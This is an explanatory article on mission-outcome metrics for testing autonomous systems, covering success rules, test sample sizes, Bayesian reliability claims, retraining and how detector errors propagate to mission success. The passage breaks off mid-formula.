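# Mission-outcome metrics for evaluating whole autonomous systems, and the data they need

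## What a mission-outcome metric measures

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a driverless taxi, delivery drone or uncrewed submarine, that carries out a task people delegate to it without continuous human control. Engineers can evaluate its parts separately, for example by measuring the range of its camera or how often its software recognises a pedestrian. They can also send the whole machine out on its task and record what happened, such as whether a drone delivered its parcel to the right garden and whether anyone got hurt on the way.

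A mission-outcome metric measures whether, or how well, a whole autonomous system achieved its mission, including whether it avoided the harms it was supposed to. A mission is a task for the whole system, with a start, an end and stated conditions. Testers define the metric in advance.

Much of the vocabulary for mission-outcome metrics comes from the US military's test offices. *Mission Focused Evaluation*, guidance from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), defines operational effectiveness as a system's overall ability to support a successful mission when representative operators use it in the intended environment. A system can meet its written specification and still lack that ability. An operational test measures it directly by having the intended users operate the whole system under realistic conditions.

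### Sensing, deciding and acting

An autonomous system repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do, and acts. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls this cycle the observe-orient-decide-act loop and warns that delay, noise or miscalibration at one stage can escalate through the rest.

Sensing, and increasingly deciding, now often depend on learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. In the guidebook's example of a driverless ground vehicle, machine learning interprets the camera video, hand-written rules plan the route, and another component combines the two and chooses when to brake or steer. An autonomous system need not contain any machine learning. At the other extreme, one general-purpose AI model can do nearly everything between the camera and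 the motors. Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents*, gave 22 such models the camera images from a simulated drone and let each model choose every movement.

A learned component gets its decision logic from patterns in its training data, not from rules that developers write out. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets the Department of Defense's rules for operational tests of AI, notes that several training runs on the same data can produce different models. A test result therefore applies to one configuration, meaning the exact hardware, software and model versions that produced it. The result also depends on the test conditions, because the data a component receives in use may differ from the data used to train or test it. This difference is called distribution shift. For example, a detector trained on summer photographs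 of walkers may miss a walker lying in snow.

### From a mission to its measures

Suppose a small uncrewed aircraft is searching for a missing hiker. A flight succeeds, and scores 1, if the aircraft reports a position within 50 metres of the hiker's true position, does so within 60 minutes of take-off, stays within its permitted area and injures no one. Any other flight scores 0. The success rate is the sum of the scores divided by the number of flights.

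The first condition is similar to one used in *ESARBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated drone search and rescue. *ESARBench* counts a victim as found when the drone's predicted coordinates are within a preset distance of the victim's true coordinates.

Testers distinguish measures of effectiveness from measures of performance. According to a glossary from the US National Academies, effectiveness concerns how well someone or something accomplishes an operational task, and performance concerns how well a system performs its function or a design feature meets its requirement. In the hiker search, the success rate is a measure of effectiveness, while battery life, camera resolution and the detector's accuracy are measures of performance. Under the Pentagon's 2025 guidebook, testers should judge the whole autonomous system mainly by measures of effectiveness and its AI components mainly by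 measures of performance.

The Department of Defense's *Mission Engineering Guide* (2023) describes how to derive a mission's measures from the top down. Analysts first write down the mission's objective and its context, including where and when it happens, who takes part, and the weather and terrain. From the objective they derive a "measure of success" for the whole mission. Then they lay out a mission thread, the sequence of tasks that leads to the objective, without yet naming who performs each one. For the hiker search, the tasks might be to launch, fly to the search area, sweep it, notice a possible person, confirm the sighting, report the position, and return. Next they assign people and equipment to the tasks. They then choose measures of effectiveness to describe what the tasks achieve and measures of performance to describe the equipment.

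The guide illustrates the levels with a battle in which the mission is to stop an enemy ground offensive. The measure of success is how much ground remains in friendly hands. The measure of effectiveness is how many of the targeted enemy forces still reach friendly troops in large formations. The measure of performance is the number of air sorties flown against the enemy forces coming up behind. The army could still lose the ground even if pilots flew every planned sortie.

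Another account of the method, *Development of a Structured Approach for Establishing Mission Engineering Requirements* (2026), starts with the broad qualities on which a mission's success depends. For aircraft that support ground troops, it ranks survivability, lethality and reliability high. A rescue service would drop lethality and rank bystander safety near the top, so the measures for the same airframe would depend on its mission.

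In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the glossaries do. The 2023 guide puts its measure of success one level above measures of effectiveness, while other testers use "effectiveness" for both. DOT&E's *Quantitative Mission-focused Measures*, guidance from about 2017, tells testers to measure mission accomplishment rather than the technical performance of one subsystem. Yet its examples of suitable measures include detection range and search rate, and a high search rate alone does not help the hiker.

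### How a failed search can score well

Area searched can be high even when a drone fails to find a missing hiker. The drone can photograph 95 per cent of its permitted area while the hiker sits in the other 5 per cent, or cover all of it from a height at which a person is two pixels wide. The measure is still tempting because a flight computer logs it automatically and it rises with every minute in the air. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey of research on people working with robot swarms, records its use as a measure of mission success for search-and-rescue robots.

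Detector accuracy, the percentage of classifications that are correct, can also mislead. If one image in a thousand shows the hiker, a detector that classifies every image as empty of people is 99.9 per cent accurate but will never find anyone. Its recall, the share of images with a person in which it detects the person, is zero. But even perfect recall doesn't help if the aircraft never flies over the right gully, or if a fault in converting image positions to map coordinates puts the reported location 200 metres off.

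MissionBench, a benchmark of simulated drone missions by Navaratnarajah and colleagues, records mission progress alongside success. For most missions, progress is the sum of each step's reduction in distance to the target, divided by the starting distance. The intermediate steps cancel, so the score is the percentage of the starting distance that the drone had closed when it stopped. A drone that starts 100 metres away and stops 10 metres short scores 90, but it fails an inspection mission, which requires it to finish within 5 metres and 15 degrees of a reference viewpoint. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 averaged 45.0 on progress and succeeded in 2.0 per cent of its runs. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate of the models at estimating the distance to the target from a single image, and succeeded in 3.3 per cent.

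These results come from simulation and from models with no special training for flight, so they are weak evidence of how a purpose-built search drone would perform. But for the kind of system tested, they support a caution from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate directly with operational performance. Area searched and detector recall still help explain why a search failed. Progress such as area searched is an intermediate outcome when it affects the final result.

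### What testers must fix before the first flight

"Locates the hiker within 50 metres in 60 minutes" sounds precise until somebody has to score real flights. DOT&E advises testers to choose their measures as test planning begins, and to work through example scenarios to check that they could score every case without ambiguity. For the hiker search that exercise produces something like this:

| To fix in advance | For the hiker search | A case the rule must settle |
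|---|---|---|
| Success rule | Reported position within 50 metres of the hiker | The drone reports two positions, one of them right |
| Time limit | 60 minutes from take-off to report | The drone sends its report at 59 minutes and the rescuers receive it at 61 |
| Forbidden harms | No exit from the permitted area, no injury | A gust pushes the drone over the line for two seconds |
| Conditions | Terrain, season, light, wind, the hiker's behaviour | Fog arrives halfway through |
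| Exposure | The number of flights, and what counts as a flight | The drone does not start |
| Threshold | The lowest acceptable success rate, say 80 per cent | The result is 79 per cent |
| Scorers | Two people who do not work for the developer | They disagree |

Exposure is the amount of operation, in missions, hours or miles, over which testers count outcomes. The test conditions should match the operational profile, which describes the conditions and tasks the system will meet in use and how often each occurs. If a third of real searches happen at night, a test with only daylight flights does not measure how well the system will perform across real searches.

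The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) requires a test strategy, written before the test, to describe each event's objective, the configuration under test, the environmental conditions, the number of runs or how testers will decide it, the variables they will measure and the sample size. The manual replaced the guidebook series that included the older DOT&E guidance. The same plan should also include data rules, because testers can't score a boundary crossing unless an instrument recorded it.

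Evaluators write down the definition of success before the flights because people who have seen the results can nearly always find a definition that suits them, often in good faith. Suppose the drone makes 20 flights. It succeeds cleanly in 13. In two it reports a position 55 metres off, in two it reports three minutes late, in one it briefly crosses the boundary, and in two it finds nobody. By the original rule the success rate is 13 out of 20, or 65 per cent, and the drone misses its 80 per cent threshold. Somebody then argues that rescuers can easily see across 55 metres, that three minutes would not have mattered to the hiker, and that wind caused the crossing. Each argument is reasonable, and together they raise the rate to 18 out of 20. If the two remaining flights took place in fog, somebody will propose discarding them as invalid, which would make the rate 18 out of 18.

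Choosing among several measures also makes it more likely that an ineffective change will look like an improvement. Suppose a software change makes no difference, but has a 5 per cent chance of looking like an improvement on any one measure through luck. Over ten independent measures, the chance that it looks like an improvement on at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Real measures overlap, so the chance would usually be lower, though still well above 5 per cent.

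MissionBench shows how much the choice of metric can affect which system looks better. Navaratnarajah and colleagues included a baseline that moved at random. It never completed a mission, yet it beat all 22 models on step efficiency, the share of the allowed steps left unused, and collided far less often than the most successful model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a side experiment on five missions, they also gave Gemini 3 Flash images at different resolutions. Low-resolution images led to more progress than high-resolution ones (75.3 against 68.4) but less success (42.9 per cent against 57.1). With so few missions the differences may be noise, but an engineer who chose the metric after seeing these results could have justified either a low-resolution or a high-resolution camera.

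There are two objections to fixing metrics early. The first is Goodhart's law, which the Department of Defense guidebook quotes in a discussion of policy, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A developer who knows the 50-metre rule may tune the drone to report any warm object quickly, since a wrong report scores no worse than no report. Changing the rule can address this, for instance by counting only the first report. The second objection is that testers learn as they go. CNAS recommends that they keep revising their metrics, and the Department of Defense guide to mission engineering also expects measures to evolve. Metrics can still be fixed in advance if each revision applies to the next set of flights and the old result stands under the old rule. Anyone who later builds an assurance case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is fit for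 a stated use) needs to know which rule produced each number.

### Comparing missions and noticing small changes

A yes-or-no success rate can be used across different kinds of missions and systems. MissionBench has four families of mission, each with its own rule for success. A patrol, for example, succeeds when the flown route overlaps sufficiently with a reference route, while a reporting mission succeeds when the drone returns the right information. Because every rule ends in success or failure, one percentage can cover all four families. The Department of Defense guide adds that a good measure should not favour a particular solution. "Located within 50 metres in an hour" meets that standard because it can compare a drone with a helicopter or a team with dogs, whereas "square kilometres per hour" favours whatever flies fastest.

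A success rate can change little or not at all when performance improves. If new software cuts the typical search from 50 minutes to 35, the success rate may not change, because both times are within the limit. Near the bottom of the scale, between the two smallest Qwen 3.5 models in MissionBench, progress rose from 18.1 to 28.6 while success rose from zero to 1.1 per cent, or about one run in ninety. DOT&E prefers continuous measures, such as time or distance, to binary ones, such as hit or miss, because continuous measures keep more information and usually need fewer trials.

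Continuous measures are hard to compare. Minutes to find a hiker and minutes to deliver a parcel do not belong on one scale, and a search that finds nobody has no finding time, only a lower bound of 60 minutes. A continuous measure can also rank systems differently from the outcome that matters. For example, Qwen 3.6 27B made less progress than GPT-5.4 (32.5 against 45.0) but completed more missions (5.6 per cent against 2.0).

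For the hiker search, it makes sense to use the yes-or-no rule to decide whether the drone passes, and to record the time and position error of every flight so that engineers can see smaller changes. Even success rates are a fair way to compare two drones only if both faced similar searches. A rate of 80 per cent over open moorland may be a worse result than 60 per cent in dense forest.

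## How many missions support a claimed success rate

If the rescue drone finds the hiker on 18 of 20 flights, its success rate on those flights is 90 per cent. Its success rate over all the searches it might fly could be much lower, because 20 flights are few and some successes may have been luck. At the usual 95 per cent level of confidence, 18 out of 20 supports a claim of only about 72 per cent, below the 80 per cent threshold.

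### Counting clean missions

Let p be the probability that the drone succeeds on any one flight. If the flights are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ. A tester who wants to claim that p is at least 90 per cent has to worry about a worse drone getting through the test by luck. So the tester chooses n large enough that a drone at exactly 90 per cent would fly a clean series no more than 5 per cent of the time:

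pⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(p).

For p = 0.9 the answer is 28.4, so the drone must fly 29 missions without a failure. A claim of 99 per cent requires 299 such missions and a claim of 99.9 per cent requires 2,995, so each extra nine in the claimed rate requires about ten times as many missions.

The 95 per cent is how often the method avoids a false claim, not the chance that this particular drone is good enough.

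One failure makes the test longer. The tester must add the probability of exactly one failure, n(1 − p)pⁿ⁻¹, to the probability of none, and the sum must still be 5 per cent or less. For a claim of 90 per cent, that raises the number of flights from 29 to 46.

| Claimed success rate | Flights if none fails | Flights if one fails | Flights if two fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
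| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Testers have to choose a column, and so the number of failures they will allow, before they start. Suppose they plan 29 flights, see one failure, and extend the test to 46. A drone with a true success rate of exactly 90 per cent then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing by luck rises from 5 per cent to about 7.

Short tests also often reject good drones. A drone with a true success rate of 95 per cent comfortably meets the 90 per cent requirement, but it would fly 29 missions without a failure only 23 per cent of the time, so a test that allows no failures would usually reject it. Planning for 46 flights with one failure allowed raises its chance of passing to 32 per cent. Giving a good system a fair chance of passing requires more flights than the minimum.

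### Rare harms per mile

For deaths and injuries on the road, miles measure exposure better than missions do, because a long journey offers more chances of a crash than a short one. If harms occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, their number over m miles follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is e^(−λm). This probability falls to 0.05 when m = 3.0/λ. To rule out a rate of λ, a tester therefore needs a run of harm-free miles about three times as long as the average distance between harms at that rate.

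*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research organisation RAND, makes this calculation for driverless cars. In 2013 the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, running day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could show the same for injuries in two months, by driving 3.9 million miles without one.

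The 275 million miles are a minimum, which is enough only if nobody dies during the test. If driverless cars had a death rate like that of human drivers, estimating it to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths. If they were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If they were 5 per cent safer, it would need 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock add that the human benchmark is itself uncertain. Drivers do not report every crash or injury, and the American death rate had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 per 100 million miles.

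The 12.5-year estimate is for a fleet of 100 cars. Google had 55 at the time and had logged 1.3 million autonomous miles. Its successor, Waymo, had passed 20 million by 2020. A larger fleet would need less time, but a company generally accumulates hundreds of millions of miles by running a service, so it gets the evidence after it has decided to deploy.

### Why testing runs out

One death per 92 million miles is frequent by aviation standards. For civil airliners, engineers most often quote a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This requirement is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

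In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out how long it would take to test for reliability of this order. They took a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the average wait would be 114 years, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate. They found an exception for a system that makes few decisions and can be tested much faster than it runs. If it handled one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. A flight controller doesn't qualify because it handles ten or more inputs a second.

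Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. They first showed that an observer who starts with no opinion should, after any period without failure, give even odds that the system will run for the same length of time again. For the hiker search, 299 clean flights would give the drone a 50 per cent chance of completing the next 300 without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini concede that total ignorance is unrealistic, so they also asked how strong a belief the observer would need. In their example, a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and an observer wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million. That observer must have put the chance at about 46 per cent before the test began, so the test raised it only slightly.

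Both results concern hand-written software, but learning from data does not weaken them. The limit they imply depends on the system and on how much testing its owners can afford, so Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, rejected readings of their work that set it at a particular number. They also noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but that these tests raised new doubts about whether the simulator and the scoring software are correct. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

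In practice, mission outcomes can be used to test a claimed success rate, but not a claim that harm is very rare. A rescue service could afford 29 test flights, and perhaps 299, so it can test a claim that the drone finds nine hikers in ten. It could not afford enough flights to show that the drone will injure a bystander less than once in ten million flights.

### Adding what engineers already believe

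Before testing begins, testers usually have evidence from design reviews, bench tests and similar machines, and using it could reduce the number of missions they need. Bayesian methods can use this knowledge, but they normally require a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people can justify one, and when failures are rare, the details they make up can determine the result.

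Conservative Bayesian inference does not require the assessor to specify a full prior distribution. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) require only a probability θ that the system meets an engineering target, such as a failure rate no higher than ε, and a lower limit on the failure rate of any real system. Many prior distributions fit these two statements. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim after the test, and reports that confidence.

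When the test has no failures, the most pessimistic prior is simple. It puts all the favourable belief on a system that only just meets the target, and all the doubt on one that only just breaks the claim, because a system that barely breaks the claim is the hardest to expose. If the claim is that the failure rate is no higher than b, then after n clean missions the confidence is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

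If the rescue service wants 95 per cent confidence that the drone fails on no more than one flight in 100, it needs 299 flights without a failure under the rule that ignores prior knowledge. It needs only 83 if its engineers are 90 per cent sure, before any test flight, that the drone meets a target of one failure in 1,000, but 569 if they are 10 per cent sure. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they reworked Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. An assessor who is 90 per cent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death to claim that they are at least as safe, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

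The result in the 69-million-mile case depends heavily on the assessor's initial belief, because the assessor starts out 90 per cent sure of something stronger than the claim and ends up 95 per cent sure of the claim itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90 per cent on safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can check simple software with established methods. That could work for part of the hiker search. A short hand-written program that turns the drone back at the boundary could justify strong confidence that the drone stays in its permitted area. Equal confidence that the drone finds people would be hard to justify, since no simple program can recognise a hiker well enough to check the learned detector.

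A strong prior belief also increases the miles needed when events contradict it. Kalra and Paddock's method takes about 5 billion miles to show a death rate 20 per cent below the human one, and about 43 people would die over that distance. With 43 deaths and the same 90 per cent prior belief, Zhao and colleagues needed 79 billion miles. No number of miles without a death can support a claim stronger than the engineering target, because the assessor stated no belief about rates below it.

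The word "conservative" can also mislead, because the method gives the most cautious answer only for the evidence and statistical model the assessor supplies. Leaving something out can make the answer too optimistic. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that decides whether a driverless car should brake. It can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by not intervening when it should. They asked how many more correct decisions the monitor needs after a single failure for the assessor to regain 95 per cent confidence. With a very long clean record before the failure, an assessor whose log distinguished the two kinds of failure needed about a thousand times as many as one whose log recorded only "failure". Under weaker prior beliefs, no finite number was enough. Peter Popov had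 earlier shown that a conservative analysis that ignores operating modes can be more optimistic than an ordinary Bayesian one that includes them. The hiker search should therefore record a missed hiker and a boundary crossing as different failures, even though both score 0.

### What the calculations assume

All these figures assume that missions are independent and that the operational profile and the system stay the same. Traditional software can violate these assumptions, but learned components make violations more likely and harder to notice.

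A detector tends to make the same mistake on similar images, so ten flights over the same heather on the same afternoon may be closer to one independent trial than to ten. If 300 clean flights come from 30 days with ten flights a day, and each day's light and ground decide the result of all ten, there are only 30 independent results. These support a success rate of about 90 per cent, rather than the 99 per cent that 300 independent results would support. Salako and Muhammad examined a related problem, in which the outcome of one decision affects the next. When they allowed for some doubt about independence, confidence at first rose with the length of the clean record but eventually fell, because an unreliable system would also produce a very long clean run if easy conditions persisted.

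The operational profile can change with the seasons. Suppose a drone succeeds on 99 per cent of summer flights and 60 per cent of flights over snow. If a quarter of real searches take place in snow, its true success rate is about 89 per cent, but a test run only in summer could easily show 99 per cent. A tester can sometimes correct for this by weighting results by season if the test included some snow, but can't convert summer results into winter ones. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody knew how to measure the difficulty of a software system's environment well enough to carry a reliability figure from one environment to another.

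Matching the season and the weather may not be enough for a learned component, because small changes in an image can change its classification. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) therefore estimate the probability that a classifier will mislabel a random input from real operation. They combine how often each kind of input occurs in use with how often the classifier errs when an input varies slightly. They tried the approach on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle. The estimate covers the classifier's reliability, not the mission's, but it explicitly accounts for input frequency and small variations, whereas a count of clean flights assumes that the flights sampled both adequately.

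Developers often deliberately break the assumption of an unchanged system by retraining models to improve them, sometimes in the middle of a test programme. When hand-written code changes, an engineer can often point to the changed lines and argue that the rest behaves as before. Retraining can adjust millions of numerical settings at once, and nobody can tell from those settings which hikers the new version will miss.

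### After the model is retrained

Suppose the drone completes 299 clean missions, enough to claim a 99 per cent success rate. Its developers then retrain the detector with winter images and fly 20 more missions, all clean. On their own, the 20 flights support a rate of only about 86 per cent, since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

The strictest response is to start again and fly 299 missions with the new version. This avoids assuming anything about how the two versions compare. Littlewood and Strigini warned that the harm a bad fix can do has no upper limit, so a long record from before the fix doesn't protect against it. But a team that retrains every month and flies 20 missions between updates could never support a claim above 86 per cent. It would also discard useful evidence if the retraining was slight.

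Pooling keeps the old version's flights in the count. If the developers could be certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, all 319 flights would support a claim of slightly over 99 per cent. They usually can't be certain, and Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to show how much this doubt weakens the claim. The table applies their formula to the drone, again assuming that the engineers were 90 per cent sure at the start that the old version failed no more than once in 1,000 flights.

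| Belief that the retrained version is no worse | Confidence that it succeeds on at least 99% of flights, after 299 old and 20 new clean flights |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 99% | 98% |
| 90% | 87% |
| 80% | 75% |

With so few new flights, the confidence ends up close to the developers' belief in their own update. At a 90 per cent belief, they would need about 134 clean flights with the new version to reach 95 per cent confidence. That is more than the 83 that the old version needed, even though they now have 299 extra flights to draw on. Zhao and colleagues found the same apparent paradox with cars. After 69 million clean miles, an updated car needed no further miles if the assessor was certain it was no worse, 19 million at 99 per cent belief, and 170 million at 80 per cent. They explain that the assessor had a strong direct belief about the old version but has only a comparison for the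 new one. An assessor with independent reasons to trust the new version should state them as well.

The assessor therefore needs evidence that the update did no harm. Developers can run the retrained detector on images recorded during the 299 flights and check that it still finds every hiker, although a different detection might have sent the drone down a different route. They can also pool the old flights with new ones for some claims but not others. If the hand-written boundary program did not change, the old flights remain fairly good evidence that the drone stays in its permitted area, so long as the new detector doesn't send it to the edge much more often. They are much weaker evidence that the new detector finds people.

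A growth curve treats successive versions as a sequence rather than as one system. Engineers plot failures against the amount of testing, fit a curve, and use it to estimate the current version's reliability or forecast a later version's. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends such curves for autonomous systems, using measures such as major failures, loss of control and incorrect decisions. The curves can show when a system is falling behind schedule and roughly when it might be ready. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019) fitted growth models to disengagements, in which a human driver takes over, from 51 months of Waymo's road tests. Waymo kept updating its software during that period. They concluded that the models could be valuable for planning tests, provided that analysts check and recalibrate the predictions.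 Their 2020 paper argues against basing safety decisions directly on the trend.

Extrapolating reliability growth calls for caution, partly because improvement usually slows. Frequent faults show up early and rare ones late. In one military command-and-control program that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, average time to failure grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Butler and Finelli extended another program's trend to the reliability that aircraft need. On that projection, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Most growth models also ignore changes in the environment, as the Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges, and they either assume that every fix works or average out the ones that don't. A smooth curve may therefore hide a retrained detector that has become worse.

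The rescue drone's developers face a more basic difficulty because 299 clean missions contain no failures to fit a curve to. They could instead plot failures from earlier versions, or an intermediate outcome such as the time to the first correct sighting. Either would help them decide when retraining no longer improves the detector enough to be worthwhile. They can then freeze the version and start counting flights.

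## How component performance relates to mission success

Test flights are slow, but engineers can run a detector over thousands of stored images in an afternoon. Predicting the mission's success rate from the detector's score would reduce the number of flights they need, but the score alone isn't enough, because success also depends on which hikers the detector misses and how the rest of the drone responds to the detector's errors.

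Suppose a drone's detector finds the hiker in 80 per cent of the frames that show one, and the camera gets five such frames per pass. If the errors are independent, the detector fails in all five frames with probability 0.2⁵, so the drone misses about 0.03 per cent of the hikers it flies over. If the detector always fails on the same fifth of hikers, perhaps those in dark clothing, the drone misses 20 per cent, and more frames would not help. The per-frame detection rate is 80 per cent in both cases, so evaluators can't distinguish them from that figure alone.

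### Between independent and identical errors

Most real detectors fall in between. Let q be the share of frames in which the detector finds a particular hiker. The detector's score is the average of q over all hikers, but its miss rate after five frames is the average of (1 − q)⁵. Any variation in q between hikers raises the miss rate above 0.03 per cent.

To find out how much q varies, engineers can measure the error rate separately for each kind of input. The reliability estimate by Dong and colleagues combines such rates over small cells of similar images:

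Σ (share of real inputs in cell i) × (error rate in cell i).

Suppose we group frames by terrain instead of by the much smaller cells. Of the frames with a hiker, 70 per cent show grass, and the detector errs on 5 per cent of these. Another 20 per cent show bracken, with 40 per cent errors, and 10 per cent show snow, with 85 per cent errors. The overall error rate is 20 per cent, so this is still an "80 per cent detector". For a mountain team whose frames are 40 per cent grass, 20 per cent bracken and 40 per cent snow, the same detector has an error rate of 44 per cent.

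If each search takes place on one kind of ground, and errors there are otherwise independent, the drone misses 4.6 per cent of the hikers it flies over. Nearly all the missed hikers are in snow. The table shows how each of the three patterns of error affects mission success, assuming that the drone flies over the hiker in 90 per cent of searches and reports an accurate position in time after 96 per cent of detections.

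| Errors of the 80 per cent detector | Hikers missed after five frames | Mission success |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every frame | 0.03% | 86% |
| Varying with terrain | 4.6% | 82% |
| Always on the same fifth of hikers | 20% | 69% |

Against a threshold of 80 per cent, the drone passes in two cases and fails in one.

Dong and colleagues also work downwards, from a safety target for the whole system to a limit for the classifier. Engineers list the ways each function could go wrong, then draw a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of faults would cause the accident and how probable each combination is. For the hiker search, the same reasoning gives 0.80 / (0.90 × 0.96), so the drone must detect about 93 per cent of the hikers it flies over. A frame score can't show whether the detector meets this requirement, because the requirement counts hikers, not frames. The calculation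 also assumes that the stages fail independently, but fog could hide the hiker and spoil the position estimate on the same flight.

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, recommend asking separately how often an AI component's output is acceptable and whether its unacceptable outputs have a persistent structure. They add that later parts of a system can dampen or amplify the component's failures. A drone that reports a hiker only after detections in three of the five frames will raise fewer false alarms but miss more people. It will miss 5.8 per cent of them even if the errors are independent.

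### Following errors through a mission

In the hiker search, detection is one step in a short chain. But a driverless car acts on every label it receives, so a wrong label changes its speed and position and leaves it less room to recover. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) shows how to calculate how such errors affect the mission.

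They start from a confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label to each true class of object. Let C(y, x) be the probability that it gives label y when the truth is x. Next they list the car's possible states, each a position and a speed. For every state and every label, they look up what the controller would do and which state the car would reach. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is

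Pr(s, s′) = Σ C(y, x), summed over the labels y that make the controller take the car from s to s′.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a complete drive gives the probability of that drive. Adding the probabilities of all the drives that obey the rules gives the probability of mission success. Existing software can do this for models with billions of states.

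In the paper's example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells, with a stretch of pavement beside cell 57. If a pedestrian is there, the car must stop in cell 56. Otherwise it must drive on. It must never stop before cell 56. Of every 15 observations of a pedestrian, the classifier labels 10 correctly, two as some other object, and three as empty pavement. A car that starts at ten cells per step has barely enough road to stop. Either "pedestrian" or "object" makes it slow down, so to stop correctly it needs one of those labels nine times in a row, then "pedestrian". The probability of this is (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 9 per cent. The paper misplaces the decimal point and gives 0.895. With the same classifier, slower cars stopped correctly more often because they had more chances to recover from a wrong label.

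Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's precision (the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are right) and its recall. Higher recall with lower precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also to stop when nobody was there. Maximising either measure would therefore make the car break one of the rules.

The chain draws a new label at every step, independently of the last. If the classifier instead gave each pedestrian the same label throughout the approach, the car would stop for the two-thirds of pedestrians it labels correctly, compared with 9 per cent when errors are independent. Persistent errors help here because the car needs many correct labels in a row, but they hurt the hiker search because one good frame in five is enough. Whether it is optimistic to assume independence therefore depends on what the mission requires.

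In *Evaluation Metrics of Object Detection for Quantitative System-Level Analysis*, a follow-up with real images, Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2023) fitted the matrix more closely to the car's decisions. They built a separate matrix for each 10-metre band of distance, since a car acts on nearby objects first. Other versions recorded only whether the detector found any pedestrian in a frame, because a car stops for a group whether it detects one member or all of them. They applied both approaches to YOLOv3, a widely used detector, on street scenes from nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings.

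Within 10 metres, YOLOv3 detected 31 of 152 labelled pedestrians. Even at the lowest maximum speed, the calculated probability that the vehicle would obey the rules was only about 20 per cent, although separating the detection results by distance had roughly doubled that probability at low speeds. With invented confusion matrices in which the detector found more than 99 per cent of pedestrians, the probability was close to 1.

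Badithela and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to their choice of a single-camera detector trained on a different set of images. Their model also leaves out tracking, which most driverless cars use to link detections of the same object across frames. They calculated all these probabilities for a static scene and did not check them by running a car on the route.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

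A Markov chain requires engineers to reduce the machine and its surroundings to a list of states, which is hard for a car in dense traffic. Another approach still tests the detector on recorded scenes but weights each error by how much it changes what the car would do. Average precision, the standard detection score, summarises precision and recall over a range of confidence thresholds, and it gives a missed parked car far away the same weight as a missed car braking just ahead.

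Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, trained a neural network on 1.2 million recorded vehicle paths to predict where a car will go, given the objects around it. To score a detector, they run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the predictions:

PKL = Σ D_KL( p(position at time t | true objects) ‖ p(position at time t | detected objects) ),

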